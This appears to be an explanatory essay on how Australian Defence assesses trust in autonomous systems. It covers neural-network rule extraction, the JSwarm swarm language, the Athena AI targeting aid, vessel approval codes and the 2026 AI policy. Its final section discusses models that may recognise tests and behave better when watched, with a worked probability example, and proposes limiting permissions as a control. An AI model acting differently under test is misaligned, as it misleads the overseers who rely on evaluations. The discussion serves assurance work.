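The robot sheepdog's behaviour is easy to explain because its designers wrote its rules. Many machines instead learn to act through neural networks, which respond quickly but whose decisions are hard to justify. Reasoning with explicit logical rules is easier to follow, but it is slow and works poorly in complex environments. In 2015 Abbass and colleagues proposed that a neural network choose the action and a second system use a set of rules to explain that choice if somebody questioned it.

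One objection is that the second system might give good reasons for an action that the network chose on other grounds. Abbass and colleagues' reply is to extract the rules from the network itself, to make the two as consistent as possible. That helps, but it doesn't guarantee a match. If the rules agree with the network in 98 situations out of 100, the two exceptions may well be unusual ones, and an operator is most likely to ask for reasons when the machine does something unusual.

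Abbass's group later removed the mismatch for one common type of network, in which each unit passes on its input if that is positive and otherwise outputs zero. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) presents a method for converting such a network exactly into a decision tree, a branching series of tests. For any pattern of active and inactive units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and the tree records which formula applies to which inputs.

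Suppose a network with one hidden unit turns a boat away from another vessel whenever the score 3 × max(0, 10 − *d*) − 6 is above zero, where *d* is the distance between them in kilometres. At ten kilometres or more, the unit is inactive and the score is −6, so the boat holds its course. Below ten kilometres, the score is 24 − 3*d*, which is positive when *d* is below eight. The network is therefore equivalent to the rule "if the other vessel is less than eight kilometres away, turn away".

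With one unit the rule is easy to read, but 20 units can have up to about a million patterns of activity, and an exact explanation covering them all might be too long to help anyone. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* acknowledges the gap between a mathematical interpretation and a common-sense one and offers ways to narrow it. Even the one-unit rule gives the operator only part of the reason, because it doesn't explain why eight kilometres is a sensible distance.

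Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2022), in *Fusing Interpretable Knowledge of Neural Network Learning Agents For Swarm-Guidance*, used exact conversion to let machines teach one another. Each agent acts through a neural network but sends what it has learned as "if … then" rules, which a human observer can inspect. The receiver tests the rules on its own task and keeps those that beat its existing ones. It then converts them back into network form and may retrain where it is still weak. On a simulated herding task, the method raised the success rate by 11 per cent and required 14.5 per cent more computation. This suggests that readable machines need not perform worse. However, the gain was in herding performance and does not show that people could judge the agents better.

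### JSwarm

Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet instead designed JSwarm, a language close enough to the machine's own workings to need no separate explainer. They modelled it on Jingulu, an Aboriginal language of the Northern Territory with only three main verbs, "come", "go" and "do". Each agent in a simple swarm is drawn towards something, driven away from it or staying put, and JSwarm assigns one verb to each of these movements. For example, the message `Dog.Come(x = 15,y = 15).Collecting.CP` means that the dog is heading to a collection point at those coordinates.

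Communication has to work in both directions. Baxter, Hepworth and colleagues (2022) observe in *On the Premise of a Swarm Guidance Ontology for Human-Swarm Teaming* that swarms send people information for making decisions, while people send back only what is needed to make the machines act. In JSwarm, a person can state an intent, such as herding a particular flock, and the dog can report its intent, behaviour and state in the same language. This is close to the mission command of machines that Abbass and Scholz had proposed, though JSwarm has a far smaller vocabulary than a human commander uses.

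A machine also has to explain its actions quickly enough to keep up with them. In the researchers' example, the controller acts every second, the planner produces a plan every five seconds, and the dog explains itself every 20 seconds. If it needed 25 seconds to compose a sentence, it would fall behind its actions and have to leave some of them unexplained.

Readable messages can make a machine's mistakes easier to spot, and the sample log seems to contain one. The flock is centred at (50, 50) and a stray sheep is at (20, 20). The dog goes to (15, 15), behind the stray, and pushes it towards the others. It then moves to a "driving point" at (75, 75) and drives the flock towards a goal at (100, 100). Under the model's own rule, the driving point should be on the far side of the flock from the goal. At (75, 75) the dog would be between the flock and the goal, and since sheep flee from the dog,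 it would push them away from the goal. A reader who knows the rule can find this apparent mistake in a minute, but few people would spot it in a stream of velocities.

The three researchers also hope that exact translation will make machines easier to check. If a swarm never accepts an unethical request, and its actions exactly match the requests it accepts, it should not act unethically. But whether an order is ethical may depend on facts it leaves out. The order "Go to (50, 50)", for example, is harmless in an empty field but may be deadly in a crowded one.

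JSwarm's exactness depends on machines whose inner workings are already simple. Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet acknowledge that complicated control methods may be very hard to explain exactly, and that a restricted language also restricts what a machine can do. A designer who chooses JSwarm may give up abilities that a neural network could have learned, but the network's rules may be too long to read.

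The researchers had not tested JSwarm on people in 2022 and left that to future work. They wanted a complex scenario for the test, because people would find a simple one trivial and see no need for explanations. The test would also need a swarm that performs badly. If JSwarm's messages made operators rely more on both the bad swarm and the good one, they would have the same effect as the explanations in the Fort Sill studies.

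## How does Defence decide that a system deserves trust?

Before operators encounter a machine, someone else has usually reviewed the evidence and decided that it is fit to use. Engineers can list the conditions a conventional machine will face, state the right response to each, and test the machine once before it enters service.

For an autonomous machine, the list of situations to test soon becomes too long. Suppose ten features of a boat's surroundings matter, such as wind, visibility and traffic, and each has five levels. That makes nearly ten million combinations, which a simulator running one a second would finish in under four months. With fifteen features, it would need about 970 years.

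Testers can instead run a random sample of trials. If a boat completes 300 without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in a hundred trips. But this figure applies only to the conditions they sampled and the software they tested. The boat may behave differently if its software has since changed through learning or an update.

*Trust & Safety* (Devitt, Horne and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of a national robotics roadmap, argues that frequent updates make a single round of assurance before sale unworkable. It suggests automating assurance with software that constantly queries machines to check that they still follow the rules. It makes an exception for places where communications fail or an enemy contests them, which is where Defence most wants machines that can act alone. A machine operating there would have to carry its own monitor.

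Abbass and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2015. They wanted autonomous agents to keep checking their understanding of their surroundings, as people do, through *continuous* verification and validation. A patrol boat, for example, might compare its predicted drift with its measured drift every minute and slow down when the two diverge. The group saw that this leads to a regress, because a software checker must itself be checked, and so must whatever checks it.

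The group accepted that machines, like people, will make mistakes, and recommended several overlapping layers of protection to keep those mistakes from being catastrophic. For example, a car body that crumples in a crash protects the passengers even if the driving software has failed.

Layers of protection help most when they fail independently. If a boat's software fails on one trip in 100 and a separate cut-off switch also fails on one in 100, both will fail on one trip in 10,000. But if both depend on the same satellite receiver, an enemy who jams it may defeat both. Layering is also harder to apply to weapons, which are meant to do irreversible damage, so much of the protection has to come from deciding in advance where and against whom people may use them.

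### A method from a workshop

The air force, DST Group and the Defence CRC held a workshop on such decisions in Canberra in mid-2019, with 104 people from 45 organisations. Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, report the results. Participants posted claims about what military AI ought to do on an online platform, attached evidence and voted. A claim went forward if more than 80 per cent of voters agreed with it and it had enough evidence and contributors. The organisers then consulted people in Defence and sorted the results into five "facets", each with a question:

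- *Responsibility*: which people answer for what an AI system does?
- *Governance*: how do people keep control of it?
- *Trust*: what would justify relying on it?
- *Law*: how can Defence keep its use within the law?
- *Traceability*: what records will show what it did?

The trust facet adapts Devitt's earlier model of competence and integrity. According to the report, systems have no integrity of their own and reflect that of the people who build and use them. Most of the topics under this facet are things Defence can inspect, such as supply chains, test results and defences against hacking.

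The voting measured what participants believed and didn't test whether their proposals work. Only 56 of the 104 participants used the platform. The report describes itself as the outcome of a single workshop, not as Defence's official position. Devitt also ran the company licensed to use the platform's intellectual property, and declared that interest. Defence used the platform free of charge.

The organisers turned the results into three tools. The first is a checklist in which developers describe the military setting, the decisions the AI will support, how it will work with its operators, and the safeguards against misuse. They also name their ethical frameworks, bring in experts, and choose suitable verification and validation methods.

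The second tool, a risk matrix, turns this into a list of jobs. For each activity, the team records the ethical issue, the action it will take, the deadline, the person responsible and the current status. The team also estimates the risk "to the project objectives" if nobody deals with the issue. A fault that endangers civilians but not the project could therefore receive a low score unless the team has made protecting civilians one of its objectives.

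Projects above a certain level of ethical risk would also need a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP). In it, the contractor tells Defence what it will test, how and at which points in the design, how it will supervise subcontractors, and how it will answer the five questions. Defence could use the plan to follow progress and prepare its legal review of a weapon. The published version is an unofficial draft. It doesn't define the level of risk that triggers the requirement, and it lets the contractor propose the tests but sets no pass mark.

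### Athena AI

The Defence CRC had meanwhile been trying out parts of the method on Athena AI, a system to support targeting decisions. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), a case study named after the report, describes the system. The software looks for people and objects that soldiers must not attack, including non-combatants, people who are surrendering or injured, and buildings that display a protected symbol such as the red cross. It alerts an operator, who makes the decision. It also shows the probability of blast damage, which changes as, for example, a targeted vehicle drives through a town.

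The team made "improved ethical decision making" one of the project's technical measures of success. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios in which people had to make hard decisions based on limited intelligence, and these shaped the user interface and the rules behind it. Workshops with lawyers, philosophers and human factors specialists then produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months, considering the software's performance and any changes in the law. The team also asked what would happen if the data were biased or the system mislabelled something, recorded the risks in a matrix, and reviewed them at every milestone.

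Roberson and colleagues say the process led to unspecified additions to the AI's training and to better records. The developers can trace every neural network to its training data, settings and results on footage not used in its training. If a network misses a red cross, an investigator can check whether its training data contained enough of them.

The process also meant that legal questions were considered earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Defence typically carries out these reviews late in a purchase, when the design is hard to change. The Athena team worked with a firm of weapons reviewers while still building the system.

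The case study gives no error rates for Athena AI because testing was still under way, so none of this shows how well the system works. Four of the case study's six authors worked for the Defence CRC, which funded the research, and a fifth worked for Athena AI. Two of the six, Scholz and Devitt, had also written the method, which drew on lessons from the project. The case is good evidence that a small company can follow the method, but it does little to show that following it makes a system safer.

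The missing error rates matter because a system that warns against attacks can still make them more likely. Suppose that 100 people are surrendering and that soldiers working alone would recognise 80 of them. In smoke, the software recognises only 60. If the soldiers look just as carefully at the 40 people it has not flagged, they will miss about eight, provided that their mistakes are unrelated to the software's. If they treat the absence of an alert as permission to fire, they will miss all 40, twice as many as without the software. Roberson and colleagues call for training on when to cross-check the system.

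They also want operators to learn how to read its confidence ratings. Participants in the 2019 workshop had asked what an AI's confidence rating of 65 per cent would mean. A classifier that knows only tanks and trucks may divide its confidence between the two when shown a tractor. A high figure for "truck" may then mean only that the tractor looks more like a truck than a tank. An enemy can also exploit the system by painting a red cross on an ammunition store, so recognising the symbol correctly doesn't establish what is inside.

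### The approval gap

A company with good evidence still needs permission to operate its machine. In civilian waters, the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) gives that permission under rules written mostly for ships with people aboard. Trusted Autonomous Systems' *Submission to the Independent Review of Domestic Commercial Vessel Safety Legislation* argued that the law was not equipped to regulate autonomous systems and asked the review to consider a separate framework with its own regulator. AMSA's *Regulatory plan* also anticipates a need for new legislation. Until that legislation is in place, many builders have to ask for exemptions.

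In April 2022 the Defence CRC published a code of practice for builders of autonomous vessels. Under the code, a builder describes how the vessel will operate, assesses the risks of its design, sets up a safety management system, works out what crew it needs ashore or aboard, and shows that the vessel can follow the international rules for avoiding collisions. The centre also provided worked examples and a template for recording the design.

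Stotz, Catton and Cameron (2024) describe in *A Case Study in the Application of Trusted Autonomous Systems* how their firm, Gibbs & Cox Australia, used the code for a new 5.85-metre uncrewed boat. They called the centre's documents invaluable and found the worked examples the most useful part. The risk assessment was less successful. They identified fewer risks through a formal analysis of possible failures than by writing the operating and emergency procedures, perhaps because writing a procedure forces people to imagine using the boat.

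The code covers vessels with an operational speed of up to 10 knots. The boat normally travels at six knots but can reach 17, so on paper it needed a full survey, but AMSA advised the firm to seek an exemption. When Stotz and colleagues wrote, they had drafted the application but not submitted it, so the case does not show whether the code leads to approval.

The code uses kinetic energy to help decide which boats can avoid a survey. Stotz and colleagues calculated that their boat would exceed the limit of 100,000 kilojoules at full speed, but they put knots into a formula that needs metres per second. With the right units, the 1,200-kilogram boat has about 46 kilojoules of energy at 17 knots, so it would pass even if the limit were 100,000 joules. This mistake made the boat look more dangerous than it was, but another could have made it look safer, which is why somebody should check a builder's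 calculations.

The code helps builders through the approval process more than it helps them prove that learned software is safe. Rachel Horne, who led the centre's assurance work, acknowledged in the University of York's *Global collaboration to share expertise* that the centre had no projects on "how to actually do assurance" and turned to York for detailed technical guidance on machine learning.

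Defence has its own rules for naval vessels. The Australian Department of Defence's *Division 5 Section 0 Chapter 01 General Requirements Part 1* (2024) puts uncrewed surface vessels of 24 metres or more in a "large" category, which would include a boat the size of *Sentinel*. For unconventional designs, the builder must agree the arrangements with the naval classification authority, which is flexible but again leaves much to negotiation. Horne later joined Defence's seaworthiness regulator, and Horne and Grimley (2024) urged Defence regulators to make trials of autonomous vessels easier while they develop the rules. Trials would produce some of the evidence regulators need.

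### The 2026 policy

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), published in March 2026 despite its copyright date, covers Defence's use of AI in everything from logistics to weapons. It requires Defence to use AI lawfully, follow five principles, and apply controls in proportion to the risk. The principles are that a human should be accountable for AI, that its effects on people should be considered, and that it should be explainable, reliable and secure, and designed to limit unintended bias and harm.

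The most concrete part is that an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, answers for what a system does at each stage of its life. When a system passes from the people who buy it to those who bring it into service, the outgoing officer must document its risks, limitations and controls and explain them to the next officer. Officers can delegate authority but remain accountable, and nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. In Abbass's theory, by contrast, a delegate, even a machine, takes on part of the responsibility when it accepts a task.

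Naming an officer ensures that somebody answers for a failure, even if that person could not have prevented it. The 2019 workshop report warned of "moral crumple zones", researcher Madeleine Elish's term for the way blame can fall on a human operator when the wider system is at fault. An officer who inherits a neural network with an undiscovered flaw could be blamed in this way. The documents that accompany each handover offer some protection, but only if the earlier officers knew what to write in them.

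Weapons developers must seek legal advice as early as possible on whether and when they need an Article 36 review. The policy allows reviews at more than one stage, which suits software that changes after its first approval. It also requires testing, continuing assurance and evaluation after use. The Accountable Officer chooses how people will control the system, from approving each action to working alongside it as a team.

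Trust is not among the five principles. The word appears only in "public trust", which Defence needs to benefit from AI, and in "trusted autonomy", which is one way it hopes to use AI. Most of what the workshop had placed under trust now falls under reliability and security. *Theory to Practice* (2024), a policy brief from the ANU Defence Institute, gives one reason for this approach. It describes trust as a human concept and says machines have no capacity for it, so efforts to build confidence in them have to focus on people. Abbass's group would agree that people have only confidence in today's machines, but it hoped to build machines that could do more.

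Critics in *The Conversation* complained in March 2026 that the policy was vague about implementation and testing. They were right about testing, because the policy calls for "robust" tests but doesn't set methods or pass marks, or require anyone independent of the project to carry them out. The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre must develop ways to monitor compliance, which suggests that some of them did not yet exist.

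No single test could suit both a payroll program and a missile, so the details the policy omits may belong in the rules for each. Australia's existing controls on weapons are somewhat more specific. According to *Meaningful human command* (2023), they include verifying the software, measuring its reliability, identifying its limitations and keeping an auditable record of decisions. A tester would still need to know how reliable a particular weapon has to be.

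### General-purpose AI

The policy also applies to "frontier models", the most capable general-purpose AI systems, but its requirement that AI perform reliably in "well-defined use cases" is hard to apply to them. The same model might summarise maintenance reports and compare possible targets, and doing the first job well is little evidence that it can do the second. Defence would therefore have to assure the model separately for each job, with the data and permissions that job involves, and detect when staff began using it for something else.

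Named accountability carries over less easily, because the company that trained the model is usually outside Defence. An Accountable Officer may not know what data the company used or when it last changed the model. To describe the model's limitations honestly, the officer would need a contract that requires the supplier to disclose both. The LEAPP's provisions for supervising subcontractors are a starting point for such a contract.

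A model that runs on a connected server may be easier to check after deployment than a boat. Its operators can run new tests every day and repeat the old ones after each update. If the model starts to fail, they can withdraw it at once, whereas a boat with a dead radio has to finish its trip.

All these checks assume that a system behaves in much the same way whether or not somebody is testing it. But advanced models sometimes produce text saying they suspect a test. This makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret, though it does not show that the models behave better because of the suspicion.

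Suppose a well-behaved model always passes a test, while a badly behaved one passes one time in ten if it doesn't recognise the test and nine times in ten if it does. A pass makes the odds that the model is well behaved ten times higher if a badly behaved model wouldn't recognise the test, but only about a ninth higher if it would. Repeating the test helps little if the model recognises it every time.

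Testers can try to make their tests more like ordinary work, and investigators can compare the results with records of what the model does in service. Defence can also return to the 2015 answer and limit the damage a model could do. If a model that summarises maintenance reports cannot send orders or change records, that limit holds whether or not the model detects that it is being watched.
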